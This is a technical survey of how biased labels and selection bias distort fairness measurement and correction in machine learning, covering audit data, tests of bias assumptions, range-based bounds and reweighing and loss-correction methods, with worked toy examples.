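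*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) studies bias by real employers. Its data come from an audit study, an experiment in which researchers send fictitious applications that differ at random in some characteristic. In this one, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities and varied the applicants' ages. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Because the résumés were designed to be otherwise comparable, the callback rates should have been equal.

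Sariola and colleagues knew that the fair callback rates were equal, but not which individual labels were wrong. To guess, they trained a random forest on the callbacks and compared its predictions for each résumé before and after changing the applicant's age. They used the estimated effect of age to choose which younger applicants would lose callbacks and which older ones would gain them, and changed labels until the rates matched.

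They used these repaired labels to test a common remedy, which equalises the callback rates of the two age groups in the training data by deleting older applicants who received no callback. The main measure was the false positive rate of younger applicants minus that of older ones, so a positive number means the model favours younger applicants.

| Random forest | Test labels | Difference in false positive rates |
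|---|---|---|
| Trained with equalised callback rates | Recorded | −3.1 points |
| Trained with equalised callback rates | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Trained on repaired labels | Repaired | +1.7 points |

The remedy seems to have gone too far and favoured older applicants according to the recorded labels, but the repaired labels show that the model still favours younger ones. The gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points with a neural network.

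The reported size of the reversal is doubtful. Given the callback counts in the data, equalising the rates requires changing about 410 labels in each age group. If the model's predictions stay the same, that could move the difference in false positive rates by at most 5.5 points. The reported change is 7.3 points, so something besides the repaired labels must have contributed. The published algorithm also gives callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated age effect, although under the paper's reasoning they should go to those with the largest.

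The model trained on repaired labels also had an advantage, because the same repair method produced its test labels. None of the models predicted callbacks well. The random forest trained on unmodified data ranked a randomly chosen applicant with a callback above one without in about 58% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sariola and colleagues also added selection bias by resampling the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers rewarded. For the neural network trained with equalised callback rates, the measured difference was 11 points in favour of older applicants on the recorded labels, but 27 points in favour of younger ones on the repaired labels.

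Using the DPD on the original audit data would have removed the need to guess which labels were wrong, because the DPD requires no labels and the random design gave both age groups a similar mix of features.

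## Whether the conditions can be checked without the true distribution

A developer sees only the observed distribution, P_D, and so cannot directly check assumptions about the fair distribution or the bias. But together the two assumptions can restrict P_D, and the developer can test whether the data meet those restrictions. Favier and colleagues worked out which restrictions follow from each of the four combinations of a fairness criterion (equal base rates or WAE) and a type of bias (label or selection). Three of the combinations can be tested this way. The fourth, equal base rates with selection bias, cannot be tested because it fits any data. It is also the combination for which minimising the DPD fails to recover the fair distribution.

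### The tests

With equal base rates and label bias, the test looks for a base rate that both groups could have had. Let p be the true base rate and p_D a group's observed base rate. Then

p_D = (1 − v) p + w (1 − p)

Let L and H be the lowest and highest observed scores in the group. Every observed score lies between w and 1 − v, provided the flips do not reverse the ranking. So w is at most L, and 1 − v is at least H. Substituting these limits gives

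(p_D − L) / (1 − L) ≤ p ≤ p_D / H

The upper limit comes from the observed scores. If some people in the group have an observed score of 0.8, at least 80% of the group's positives must have kept their label, so the true base rate is at most the observed base rate divided by 0.8.

Each group has its own interval, and Theorem 6.1 in Favier et al. requires the intervals to overlap. Theorem 6.2 adds that every base rate in the overlap is possible, because some flip chances would produce the observed data from it. In the label version of the high-and-low example, where the true fair base rate is 1/2, the interval runs from 1/6 to 5/8 for a₀ and from 3/8 to 5/8 for a₁. The intervals overlap, so the assumptions pass the test, but the fair base rate could be anything from 3/8 to 5/8.

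The tests for WAE compare people who have the same features but belong to different groups. Under label bias, each group's observed score is a linear function of the same true score. Plotting one group's observed score against the other's for every combination of features must therefore give points on a straight line (Theorem 6.6). This test needs at least three combinations, since a line fits any two points. Under selection bias, each group's observed odds are a constant multiple of the same true odds, so the ratio between the two groups' odds must be the same for every combination of features (Theorem 6.8).

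For equal base rates with selection bias, Theorem 6.3 requires only that

(b+ / b− in a₁) / (b+ / b− in a₀) = (observed base-rate odds in a₁) / (observed base-rate odds in a₀)

Some selection chances satisfy this equation whatever the observed odds are, so no dataset can fail.

### Two toy datasets

Favier and colleagues illustrate the tests with two small datasets, of 100 and 180 people, that record each person's sex, degree and label. The table gives the number of positive labels in each category. The calculations below treat the share of positive labels in each category as an exact observed score.

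| Positive labels | Men, 100-person dataset | Women, 100-person dataset | Men, 180-person dataset | Women, 180-person dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| PhD | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

In the 100-person dataset, men's scores include both 0 and 1, so their interval is a single point, the observed base rate of 5/7 (about 0.71). This lies outside the women's interval, which runs from 10/37 to 15/37 (about 0.27 to 0.41), so the dataset fails the test for equal base rates with label bias. The 180-person dataset passes because the men's interval, 1/3 to 5/6, overlaps the women's, 1/6 to 2/3. The fair base rate could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

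The results are reversed for WAE with label bias. In the 100-person dataset, women's scores are two-thirds of men's for every degree, so the relationship is linear. In the 180-person dataset, women with a bachelor's degree or a PhD have the same scores as men, but women with a master's have half the men's score, so no straight line fits all three points.

Both datasets fail the test for WAE with selection bias. In the 180-person dataset, men and women with a bachelor's degree have equal odds, but among people with a master's, men's odds are four times women's.

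| Assumptions | 100-person dataset | 180-person dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates, label bias | Fails | Passes |
| WAE, label bias | Passes | Fails |
| WAE, selection bias | Fails | Fails |
| Equal base rates, selection bias | Cannot fail | Cannot fail |

A developer learns more from some passes than from others. In the 100-person dataset, WAE with label bias has only one solution that preserves the ranking. Men's scores of 0 and 1 mean that all the men's labels are correct, so assessors must have recorded a third of the women's positives as negative. The true scores are then 0, 3/4 and 1 for both sexes.

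In the 180-person dataset, equal base rates with label bias allow a much wider range of true scores. The true score could be anywhere from 1/2 to 1 for a man with a master's degree, and from 0 to 1/2 for a woman with one.

### What a pass or a fail proves

The theorems give conditions that P_D must meet if the assumptions are true, but data can meet those conditions for other reasons. The theorems therefore do not support Favier and Calders' later claim that, for the three testable combinations, a developer can "confirm" bias from the observed scores alone. Unbiased data from a population where WAE holds would pass both WAE tests, because the two groups' scores would be identical. The 100-person dataset would look the same if all its labels were right and women's chances really were two-thirds of men's.

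A failure is more informative, but it only shows that at least one assumption is wrong, and that may not be the one the developer suspects. The 180-person dataset fails both WAE tests, but it is exactly what would result under WAE if assessors overlooked half of the positives among women with a master's degree and labelled everyone else correctly. The tests do not allow for this explanation because they are based on the assumption that bias does not depend on features.

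The two explanations lead to different decisions. If assessors undervalued women's master's degrees, a woman with a master's has a true score of 2/3, the same as a man with one, and the best classifier accepts her. If a developer instead trusts the combination that passed, they would take her true score to be at most 1/2, and a master's degree would be worth more to a man than to a woman in the supposedly fair world.

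The interval test also requires that label flips do not reverse the ranking within a group. Suppose that in the 100-person dataset, the men's labels are right, but assessors recorded every positive woman as negative and about 95% of negative women as positive. Both true base rates are then 5/7, and label bias fits the data. Only common sense lets us reject this explanation, which is absurd because it would give women with a bachelor's degree a true score of 1 and women with a PhD a score of about 0.3.

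The proof of Theorem 6.1 treats the ranking assumption as harmless, which is correct if the flips reverse the ranking in both groups or in neither, but not if they reverse it in only one. Sharma and Deshpande require v + w < 1, which rules out such reversals.

### Two fair worlds behind the same data

Selection bias leaves even more room for different explanations of the same data. The data in the selection version of the running example could arise if group a₀ lost half of its positives or if group a₁ lost half of its negatives. The table compares the fair distributions that each explanation implies.

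| | If a₀ lost half of its positives | If a₁ lost half of its negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original positives and negatives, a₀ | 100 and 100 | 50 and 100 |
| Original positives and negatives, a₁ | 100 and 100 | 100 and 200 |
| True scores for high and low, both groups | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2/3 and 1/9 |
| Fair base rate | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Both worlds satisfy equal base rates and WAE, so requiring both criteria would not distinguish between the worlds. More data from the same source would not help either, because the observed distribution is the same in both.

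These are two of infinitely many possibilities. The observed base-rate odds of 1/2 and 1 fix the ratio of the two groups' selection effects at 2, but any fair base rate strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with it. For base rates between 1/5 and 4/5, the best classifier accepts high people and rejects low people. Below 1/5 it rejects everyone, and above 4/5 it accepts everyone.

The right decisions are therefore the same in both worlds in the table if the cut-off is one half. But a lender that needs a 75% chance of repayment should accept high people if the fair base rate is 1/2 and reject them if it is 1/3.

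### Estimated scores

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the observed scores exactly. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their tests require this, that meeting this requirement is a significant challenge in practice, and that some of the conditions are too strict to use unless they are relaxed.

The interval test is especially fragile because it depends on the most extreme scores in each group. Suppose the 180-person dataset also records field of study, and three of the women with PhDs share a rare field. If each has a 2/3 chance of a positive label, all three will be labelled positive about 30% of the time. When that happens, a model that uses the observed rate as its score gives them a 1. The women's upper limit then falls from 2/3 to 4/9, and the developer wrongly rules out a fair base rate of 1/2.

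With more small categories, such accidents are almost inevitable. If the 30 women with PhDs were split across ten fields, three in each, the chance that at least one field had only positive labels would be about 97%. In the extreme case, everyone has a unique combination of features, and a model that memorises the data gives everyone a score of 0 or 1. Each group's interval then shrinks to its observed base rate, so the test rejects label bias whenever the observed base rates differ at all.

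A model that is too simple has the opposite effect. If it gives everyone in a group the same score, the group's interval runs from 0 to 1 and the test always passes. A developer could therefore get either result by choosing how flexible the model is. Confidence intervals for the scores would help with sampling error, but not with a model that cannot represent the true relationship.

The WAE tests use the whole range of scores, which makes them less sensitive to a single bad estimate. Favier and colleagues suggest a practical version, in which the developer changes each person's group in the model's input and compares the scores before and after. A high linear correlation between the scores would suggest label bias, and one between the odds would suggest selection bias.

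However, a high correlation is much weaker evidence than an exact linear relationship. Suppose WAE holds, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of one group's positives are missing. This is pure selection bias, but the two groups' scores still have a correlation of about 0.98. A developer working with estimated scores could easily mistake this selection bias for label bias.

### Reporting a range

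If several fair distributions fit the data, a developer can report the range of values that a metric could take across them. Statisticians call this partial identification.

In the selection version, 50 of a₀'s 200 members are missing, and the classifier that accepts everyone high accepts 60 of the 150 who remain. It accepts 50% of a₁, so the measured DPD is 0.10, although the true value is 0. Suppose the developer knows only how many people are missing. The classifier might accept anywhere from none to all of them, so its acceptance rate in the full group is between 60 and 110 in 200, or 30% to 55%. The true DPD could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.20.

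An assumption about who is missing can reduce this range to a single value. If the missing people are a random sample of a₀'s positives, the classifier would accept 80% of them, the same rate as for the positives who remain. That adds 40 acceptances, for a total of 100 in 200, and makes the DPD exactly zero. However, this assumption cannot be confirmed from the data on the other 150 people.

Zhu, Sabri and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, develop a general method for handling selection bias. They borrow the concept of possible repairs from database research. A repair is a complete dataset that contains all the biased data and is consistent with what the developer knows about the target population and about how people entered the data. They call the range between the metric's lowest and highest values over all repairs the consistent range.

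The developer has to name a set of variables that accounts for selection, meaning that within each group, people with the same values of these variables are equally likely to be in the data whatever their other features. For demographic parity, the upper bound is then

highest acceptance rate in a₁ at any value of those variables − lowest acceptance rate in a₀ at any value

This assumes that group a₁ has the higher acceptance rate. In the running example, selection depends on the true label, and the classifier accepts 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups. The true DPD could therefore be as high as 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

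External statistics narrow the range. If the developer knows how the selection variables are distributed in each group of the target population, the range becomes a single value. In the example, the developer would need to know the true base rates, which a developer who suspects selection bias usually doesn't.

Zhu and colleagues proved that another set of variables, one that excludes the label, can always be used instead. In the example, it is enough to know from a survey that half of each group is high. In Zhu and colleagues' police example, selection depends on where people live and on sociocultural traits, so the developer would need population statistics on these for each racial group.

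Zhu and colleagues give an intermediate bound for cases where outside statistics cover only some of the variables. The published formula subtracts the highest possible acceptance rate for a₀, but the proof requires the lowest. A developer who used the formula as printed could get an upper bound that is too low and so certify an unfair model.

*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) tested ranges for a fairness metric on incomplete data by constructing every distribution in a simple family that matched the available statistics. In 25,000 trials where the researchers knew the full distribution, the range always contained the metric's true value, and the average over the range was usually close to it. Many of the distributions behind the ranges were unrealistic, so the researchers recommend using outside information to narrow them. The trials also used statistics calculated from the true distribution,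 which therefore always matched them. Real statistics may come from a different year or population, so the range could miss the true value.

### How much bias would change the conclusion

Sensitivity analysis calculates how far an assumed amount of bias could change the result. Fawkes and colleagues built a general tool for this, which needs only each person's group, recorded label and prediction as data. The analyst draws a causal graph of how the bias arises and sets a limit on it, such as a maximum share of wrong labels or missing people. An optimiser then finds the lowest and highest values the metric could take within that limit.

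One of their experiments used a model trained to satisfy equalised odds on the Adult income dataset. When up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing, the upper bound on the equalised odds gap reached the largest value the metric can take. Such a small amount of bias can have this effect because error rates are calculated within subgroups. If one group's positives make up only 4% of the data, errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them.

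This is a worst case, and errors would not usually all fall within one subgroup. But a developer who knows only that at most 5% of labels are wrong cannot rule it out. Across 14 benchmark datasets, demographic parity was the most robust metric, as expected, since it does not use labels. Metrics that compare precision were the least robust.

With the tool, analysts can also easily see which assumption produces a narrow range. Fawkes and colleagues first reproduced the COMPAS results of Fogliato and colleagues, in which anyone without a recorded rearrest could be a hidden reoffender. When they then assumed that features had no effect on who was mislabelled, the ranges narrowed sharply and the false negative rate became a single value. The interval and straight-line tests rely on the same assumption. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create "a false sense of security" and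 advise analysts to run a version with few assumptions first.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) handles selective labels by assuming a limit on how much people without a recorded outcome can differ from people with one. The paper applies this to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, which knew who defaulted only among the applicants it had funded. If the limit, Γ, is 1.5, unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded features.

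They evaluated a credit score by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. If unfunded applicants were no different from funded ones with the same features, the error would be 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others, making it about 24% higher for the lower-income group. The ranges for the two income groups do not overlap until Γ reaches 1.69. Anyone arguing that there might be no gap would have to believe that unfunded applicants are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features.

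A loan officer can at least discuss that question, and some evidence bears on it. Rambachan and colleagues suggest checking whether rejected applicants defaulted on other credit products. If the bank assigns cases to officers at random, the loans that lenient officers approve also provide some evidence about people whom strict officers reject.

However, the conclusion depends on the metric. Rambachan and colleagues also measured how often the credit score ranks a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter. The rate was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group, so there was almost no gap to explain.

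Valdrighi and colleagues give a sufficient condition for lenders who fill in missing labels with predictions. The difference in true base rates is guaranteed to be at most 10 percentage points if the difference calculated with predicted labels is at most 5 points and prediction errors among rejected applicants distort it by at most 5 points. Nobody observes those errors, so the method estimates them from applicants whom any earlier version of the lending policy accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected applicants. This works only if approvals did not depend on hidden information about repayment and earlier policies accepted at least some people of every type.

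### A comparison that missing labels cannot change

Even without limits on the missing outcomes, a developer can sometimes prove that one algorithm is better than another. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, start with an algorithm already in use and make the assumption most favourable to it, that it would be right about everyone whose outcome is missing. If another algorithm still has a lower error rate in both groups without a larger DPD, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

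For example, suppose a lending algorithm rejects all applicants of a certain type, and two equally large groups each contain 100 of them. Under an earlier policy, 70 of the 100 in each group received loans, and 56 repaid. The algorithm looks best if the other 30 would all have defaulted. Even then, rejecting everyone is wrong for 56 people per group, while accepting everyone is wrong for 44. Accepting everyone therefore makes fewer errors whatever the other 30 would have done, and the DPD stays the same because both groups gain 100 acceptances.

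If only 50 of the 100 had received loans and 40 had repaid, the comparison would be inconclusive. Although 80% of the known borrowers repaid, the other 50 people might all have defaulted if given loans. In that case, rejecting everyone would be wrong for 40 people and accepting everyone would be wrong for 60.

Liu and colleagues proved that whenever the current algorithm fails this check, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups whatever the missing outcomes are, and they showed how to construct it. The result applies to classification error and demographic parity, and it requires some recorded outcomes of both kinds for almost every combination of features. It does not identify the fair distribution. The alternative is no further from demographic parity than the current algorithm, but it remains an assumption that demographic parity is the right target.

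### Which fair world to assume

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian explain why some assumptions are unavoidable in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as ability, from the observed space, which contains measurements such as test scores. Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim that a decision is fair relies on an assumption about that space or about how the measurements relate to it.

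Friedler and colleagues call such assumptions worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are essentially accurate. Under "we are all equal" (WAE), the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, so any large difference in the measurements comes from distortion. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) presents these worldviews as two extremes. Friedler and colleagues' version of WAE is closer to equal base rates than to WAE as Favier and colleagues define it, which allows groups to differ in their features.

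The choice makes a large difference in the 100-person dataset, where half of the women with a master's degree and three-quarters of the men have a positive label. The men's data are accurate in every case in the table.

| Assumption | True score, woman with a master's | Women's true base rate |
|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | 0.50 | 27% |
| WAE, label bias | 0.75 | 41% |
| Equal base rates, selection bias | 0.87 | 71% |

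All three assumptions fit the data perfectly. A developer who accepts the first leaves the women's scores unchanged, one who accepts the second multiplies them by 1.5, and one who accepts the third multiplies the women's odds by 6.75. The third adjustment gives a woman with a master's a higher score than a man with the same degree. It removes a bias if the missing women exist, and otherwise adds one.

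Better evidence might reveal whether assessors underrated the women in the data, but even a complete and accurate record would not settle what the fair distribution is. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that checks its lending model for fairness but sets interest rates with an older model. If the older model charges one group more, members of that group will find their loans harder to repay, and the bank's own pricing will have helped create the difference in base rates of repayment. Even if every repayment record were correct, people could still disagree about whether the fair distribution should contain that difference.

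The same dispute underlies Favier and Calders' worry that imposing demographic parity may be "merely an instance of affirmative action". Requiring equal positive rates can bring a model closer to the truth if the fair distribution has equal base rates. Otherwise, the requirement is a policy of favouring one group, which may still be justified, but on grounds other than accuracy.

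## Corrections that model the bias, and what each must know

A developer who has decided which fair world and type of bias to assume can correct for that bias directly, instead of minimising a metric on the biased data. Each correction requires a fact that the data do not contain, such as how many positives are missing. In the high-and-low example, the true scores are 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups, and the bias removes or mislabels half of group a₀'s positives.

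### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called reweighing. It leaves features and labels alone and gives each person a weight that depends on their group and recorded label:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

The numerator is the share of examples that would have both the given group and the given label if the two were independent. In the selection version, a₀ has 50 positives and 100 negatives, and a₁ has 100 of each.

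| Selection version | a₀ | a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a positive | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Weight of a negative | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Effect on everyone's odds | × 1.5 | × 0.75 |
| Score for high, before and after | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Score for low, before and after | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.20 → 0.16 |

The groups now have equal positive rates, but those rates are too low. Selection halved a₀'s odds, so the right correction would double them and leave a₁ alone. Kamiran and Calders designed the weights to preserve the overall positive rate in the data, which is 150 in 350 (43%) here, compared with 50% in the fair distribution. Favier and colleagues point out that reweighing is the inverse of selection bias when the data and the fair distribution have the same overall positive rate. That would be true here if a₁ had also lost half of its negatives. The weights would then double a₀'s odds and halve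 a₁'s, making every score correct.

With a cut-off of one half, the wrong level does no harm in this example. But a lender that requires a 78% chance of repayment would reject everyone, even though high people have an 80% chance. Someone who knows the true overall rate can correct the error by multiplying all the odds by 4/3. Blum and Stangl's version of reweighting avoids the problem by matching a₀'s ratio of positives to negatives to a₁'s, which requires assuming that a₁'s data are intact.

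Reweighing also assumes equal fair base rates, and it is suited only to selection bias. In the label-bias version, it gives scores of 0.55 and 0.17 for a₀ and 0.71 and 0.13 for a₁, so people with the same record still get different scores depending on their group.

Some learning algorithms can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also propose duplicating and deleting people until the four combinations of group and label have the right sizes. In one variant, preferential sampling, they duplicate and delete the people closest to the decision boundary, because those people are the most likely to have been harmed or helped by discrimination. They found that this variant removed much of the measured disparity with little loss of accuracy on the recorded labels. But it doesn't correct properly for missing positives, because it changes the mix of features among each group's positives, which selection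 by group and label preserves. In the selection version, it gives a₀ scores of 0.89 and 0.20, and a₁ scores of 0.70 and 0.07.

### Weights from selection probabilities

If the developer knows each person's chance of staying in the data, the correct weight is one divided by that chance, which is 2 for a₀'s remaining positives. If the assumed chance is wrong, the weights and the resulting scores will be wrong too. A developer who believes that three-quarters of a₀'s positives are missing counts each remaining one four times and gets scores of 0.89 and 0.33.

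These chances depend on the true label, so an organisation will rarely know them. Selection by features is easier to handle. Kallus and Zhou use weights proportional to

chance of being in the target population / chance of being in the training data

for each combination of features and group. To estimate a true positive rate, they divide the total weight of the accepted positives by the total weight of all positives in the group. Because the calculation stays within one group, multiplying all of a group's weights by the same number changes nothing.

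In the earlier bank example, a₀'s approved positives were 80 high people and 5 low ones, which inflated the measured true positive rate to 94%. The bank had approved only a quarter of the low people, so each approved one gets a weight of 4. The 5 then count as 20, and the rate becomes 80 out of 100, or 80%, which is correct.

If the bank kept the rejected applications, it can calculate these weights itself by modelling which applicants it approved. The police have no records of people they didn't stop, so the stop-and-frisk study needed a benchmark, meaning a separate source that describes the whole population, and used the census. Kallus and Zhou capped the weights at 10, which keeps a few records from dominating the result but undercorrects for the residents whom the police stopped least. If the bank had approved no low people in a₀, weighting could not have made up for their absence from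 the data.

Weighting also requires that nothing outside the recorded features links selection to the label. Kallus and Zhou mention loan applicants who go elsewhere, and whose other options depend on their creditworthiness. A perceptive loan officer causes a similar problem. Suppose the quarter of low applicants the officer selects includes 10 who repay instead of 5. Weighting counts them as 40, and the estimated true positive rate falls to 80 in 120, or 67%. A developer would then try to close a nonexistent gap with a₁.

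Feature weights can't correct selection by label either. In the selection version, a survey might show that half of a₀ is high, though only 40% of the sample is. Weighting the sample to match the survey corrects the mix of features but leaves the scores at 2/3 and 1/9.

### Parity on an unlabelled sample

Wick and colleagues add their parity penalty, computed on unlabelled data, to an ordinary training objective:

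log loss on the labelled data + η × (average score of a₀ − average score of a₁)²

The log loss measures how badly the scores fit the recorded labels. The averages come from the unlabelled sample, and η determines how strongly the objective enforces parity.

In the selection version, a flexible model with a very large η gives scores of about 0.75 and 0.15 for a₀ and 0.75 and 0.16 for a₁. These are almost the same scores that reweighing gives, and for a similar reason. The penalty contains no information about which group's data are biased, so the model shifts both groups' scores.

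A developer who trusts a₁'s labels can do better by fitting a₁ separately and then fitting a₀ with its average fixed at a₁'s 0.5. This gives exactly 0.8 and 0.2, and it isn't a coincidence. Let k be the chance that a person with given features stays in the data, s_D the observed score and t the fitted score. At the best fit with a fixed average, the quantity

k (t − s_D) / (t (1 − t))

has to be the same for everyone in the group. If t is the true score, it always equals b− − b+, which is 0.5 here. So the log loss picks out the true scores from all those with the right average, provided that selection depends only on group and label and the model is flexible enough. Under label bias it picks the wrong ones, 0.65 and 0.35, as calculated earlier.

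Assuming equal base rates can do harm even when nobody is missing or mislabelled. Suppose only 30% of a₀ is high, and the correct scores are 0.8 for high members and 0.2 for the rest, so the group's true base rate is 0.38. Fixing a₀'s average at 0.5 raises those scores to about 0.87 and 0.34.

### Reweighing for label bias

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, imagine an assessor who tries to be accurate but is biased against some groups. They assume that the observed scores are as close to the true scores as a given amount of disparity allows. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

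For demographic parity, this assumption implies that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same constant for everyone in a group. That is the formula for selection bias, although Jiang and Nachum are writing about labels. Random relabelling within a group doesn't fit the assumption because it changes the scores linearly.

Labelling errors could turn true scores of 0.8 and 0.2 into 2/3 and 1/9, but only if assessors mislabelled one in six positives at the higher score and four in nine at the lower. They would then overlook good candidates more often when the record looks weak, which is arguably more realistic than overlooking them at random, regardless of the record.

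The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train a model and compare the group's average score with the overall average.
2. If the group's average is too low, increase the weight of its positives relative to its negatives.
3. Retrain with the new weights, and continue until the gap closes.

Jiang and Nachum prefer weights to new labels partly because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

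If a₀ is the only protected group and the assessors behave as in the one-in-six example, the procedure doubles a₀'s odds and recovers the true scores. In the label version, where assessors mislabel half of all positives whatever their record, it multiplies the odds by about 3.7 and stops at scores of 0.71 and 0.29. These scores are wrong, although their average and the resulting decisions are right. You can't tell from the data alone which kind of assessor produced the labels.

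Someone also has to supply the target rate. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, Jiang and Nachum changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Their method reached 96.2% accuracy on the true labels, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model and 97.9% for one trained on correct labels. But they had given the method the correct proportion of 2s, about 10%. In hiring or lending, the corresponding number is the fair base rate, which is usually what people disagree about.

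If the weights are right, the model provably approaches the true scores as the data grow. The guaranteed rate is very slow with many features. With ten features, halving the error bound takes about 17 million times as much data. The bound improves if the features vary in only a few independent ways.

### Correcting for known flip rates

When labels flip at random within each group, Wang and colleagues change the training loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Let L₁ be the model's loss if a person's true label is positive, and L₀ the loss if it is negative. With v and w as the chances that a positive and a negative label flip, the corrected losses are

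recorded positive: ((1 − w) L₁ − v L₀) / (1 − v − w)

recorded negative: ((1 − v) L₀ − w L₁) / (1 − v − w)

In the label version, v is 0.5 and w is zero for a₀. A recorded positive then counts as two positives minus one negative, and a recorded negative counts as itself. The 100 high people, with 40 recorded positives and 60 recorded negatives, are correctly counted as 80 positives and 20 negatives. The 100 low people are correctly counted as 20 positives and 80 negatives.

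The correction can give impossible counts in small subgroups. If 6 of 10 people happen to have a positive label, it gives 12 positives and −2 negatives.

Wang and colleagues also correct the fairness constraint, but they use the faulty formula for error rates discussed earlier. The constraint would therefore reject the right classifier even if the developer knew v and w exactly. It is safer to calculate the rates from the corrected counts, which give 80 accepted positives out of 100.

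A rough guess at the flip rates can be enough to get the decisions right, though a bank that sets interest rates from the scores could not rely on one. With w at zero, the correction divides a₀'s observed scores by 1 − v. If the developer assumes that v is 0.4, the corrected scores are 0.67 and 0.17, and at 0.6 they are 1 and 0.25. With a cut-off of one half, any assumed value above 0.2 and up to 0.6 gives the right decisions. Anything above 0.6 gives a score above 1, which is impossible.

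A second method, group-weighted peer loss, requires the developer to know only 1 − v − w for each group, rather than v and w separately. It compares how well the model predicts a person's recorded label with how well it predicts the label of another, randomly chosen member of the group. A model gains nothing by always guessing the more common label, because that guess is equally likely to match the random label. However, Wang and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising errors on the true labels only when half of each group is truly positive.

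Flip rates seldom come with the data, and estimating them from the biased labels requires further assumptions. An audit is more direct. Suppose experts re-examine 90 randomly chosen people from a₀'s recorded negatives and find that 30 are truly positive. If no negatives were recorded as positive, this implies that v is 0.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.56. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* similarly advises seeking out several possible target labels and comparing them. It also warns that under label bias, adding more members of a disadvantaged group to the training data can make matters worse for them. This is a reason to use scarce expert labels for checking rather than training.

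*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looks for individual wrong labels by estimating how strongly each training example contributed to a model's mistakes on test data. The examples with the most influence are candidates for relabelling. This method avoids assuming a flip rate, but it needs true labels for the test data to identify the model's mistakes. If the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, a correct prediction for an underrated person counts as an error, and the method may flag the accurate training labels that led to it.

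### Leaving out the group

The simplest correction is unawareness. WAE justifies it, because a model of a fair distribution that satisfies WAE does not need group membership.

The biased labels remain, though, and the model learns an average over both groups. In the label version it gives everyone 0.6 for high and 0.15 for low. In the selection version it gives 0.75 and 0.16, the same as reweighing. Unawareness and reweighing agree whenever the mix of features among positives is the same in both groups, and likewise among negatives. Unawareness treats people with equal records equally, and gets their decisions right if the bias isn't too severe, but it doesn't recover the true scores.

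Its known weakness is redlining, in which other features, such as neighbourhood, can stand in for group. Kamiran and Calders measured this by training decision trees with and without the sensitive attribute. The table shows the gap in positive predictions between the groups.

| Dataset | With the attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| US census income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
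| US communities and crime | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Removing the attribute made a large difference only in the Dutch data, which shows that deleting a column often changes very little. These gaps don't measure how much of the disparity was bias, since WAE allows groups with different features to have different rates.

WAE can also fail because the data lack a relevant feature. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a mortgage applicant whose family could help with payments after a job loss. If family support is more common in one ethnic group and the bank can't observe it, ethnicity will improve the bank's predictions. They point out that using ethnicity this way is still illegal. The reasons for leaving it out are legal and ethical, and doing so may make the model less accurate even on perfect data.

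Developers who drop the attribute from the model should still keep it somewhere, because they need it to measure fairness at all.

### Steering to an ideal distribution

Sharma and colleagues don't model how the bias arose. They look for the smallest change to the data that would make the distribution ideal, so that the best classifier on it is exactly fair. Their problem is to find the distribution Q that solves

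minimise KL(Q ‖ P_D), subject to Q being ideal

This requirement is intractable in general, but for a single normally distributed feature it reduces to the three matching conditions given earlier. Several features give similar equations. Reweighing can equalise the base rates first, so Sharma and colleagues describe their method as a possible second stage that moves the features.

The correction has two versions. The first changes only the disadvantaged group, and a computer can solve it reliably because the problem is convex. The second changes both groups and isn't convex, so for a single feature the spread is chosen by searching over a grid of values. In one simulation with a large demographic parity gap, changing both groups removed the unfairness while staying close to the original data, whereas changing one group required a much larger change.

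Sharma and colleagues also applied the method to a language model's internal representations of short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. Steering reduced the difference in true positive rates between men and women for every profession, with accuracy similar to that of other steering methods. They measured fairness against the recorded professions, so the experiment doesn't test whether steering recovers a fair distribution from biased labels.

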